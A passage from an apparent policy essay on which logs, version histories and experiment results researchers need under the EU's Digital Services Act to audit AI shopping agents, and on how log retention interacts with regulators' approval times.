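An agent's purchase history, like a YouTube watch history, does not show which options were on offer. If a shopping agent buys the cheapest suitable product in only 45% of tasks, the search tool may need fixing because it finds that product only half the time, even though the model buys it in 90% of those cases. Or the search tool may find the product 90% of the time, and the model may need fixing because it buys it in only half of those cases.

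An *action log* records what the agent did, such as opening a page or paying. A log of *tool calls* records each request the model sent to a tool and what came back, so it would show whether the cheapest product was ever in the search results. It is equivalent to a record of which videos a recommender offered. The DSA was written with feeds and search results in mind, but it does not define "data", so researchers can request such logs, though companies can argue that the right of access does not cover them.

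The auditor also needs a *version history* with the date of every change to the model, its hidden instructions, its tools and its safety filters. ChatGPT-5's behaviour largely reversed between August and October 2025, though its name stayed the same, and a version history could have shown what OpenAI changed.

The EU's regulation already names only one item on this list, the results of company experiments. If OpenAI gave a random tenth of its users an agent that paid without asking for confirmation, researchers could ask how many more unwanted purchases that group made, provided the agent counts as part of the designated service. Researchers have no such right for agents from companies that the Commission has not designated.

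A company may delete these logs before a researcher's application for them is approved. OpenAI keeps temporary chats for 30 days, according to Lorente and Gardhouse, while the Irish regulator can take 80 working days to decide on an application. It would be safer for researchers to request logs from a future period and ask the company to keep them.
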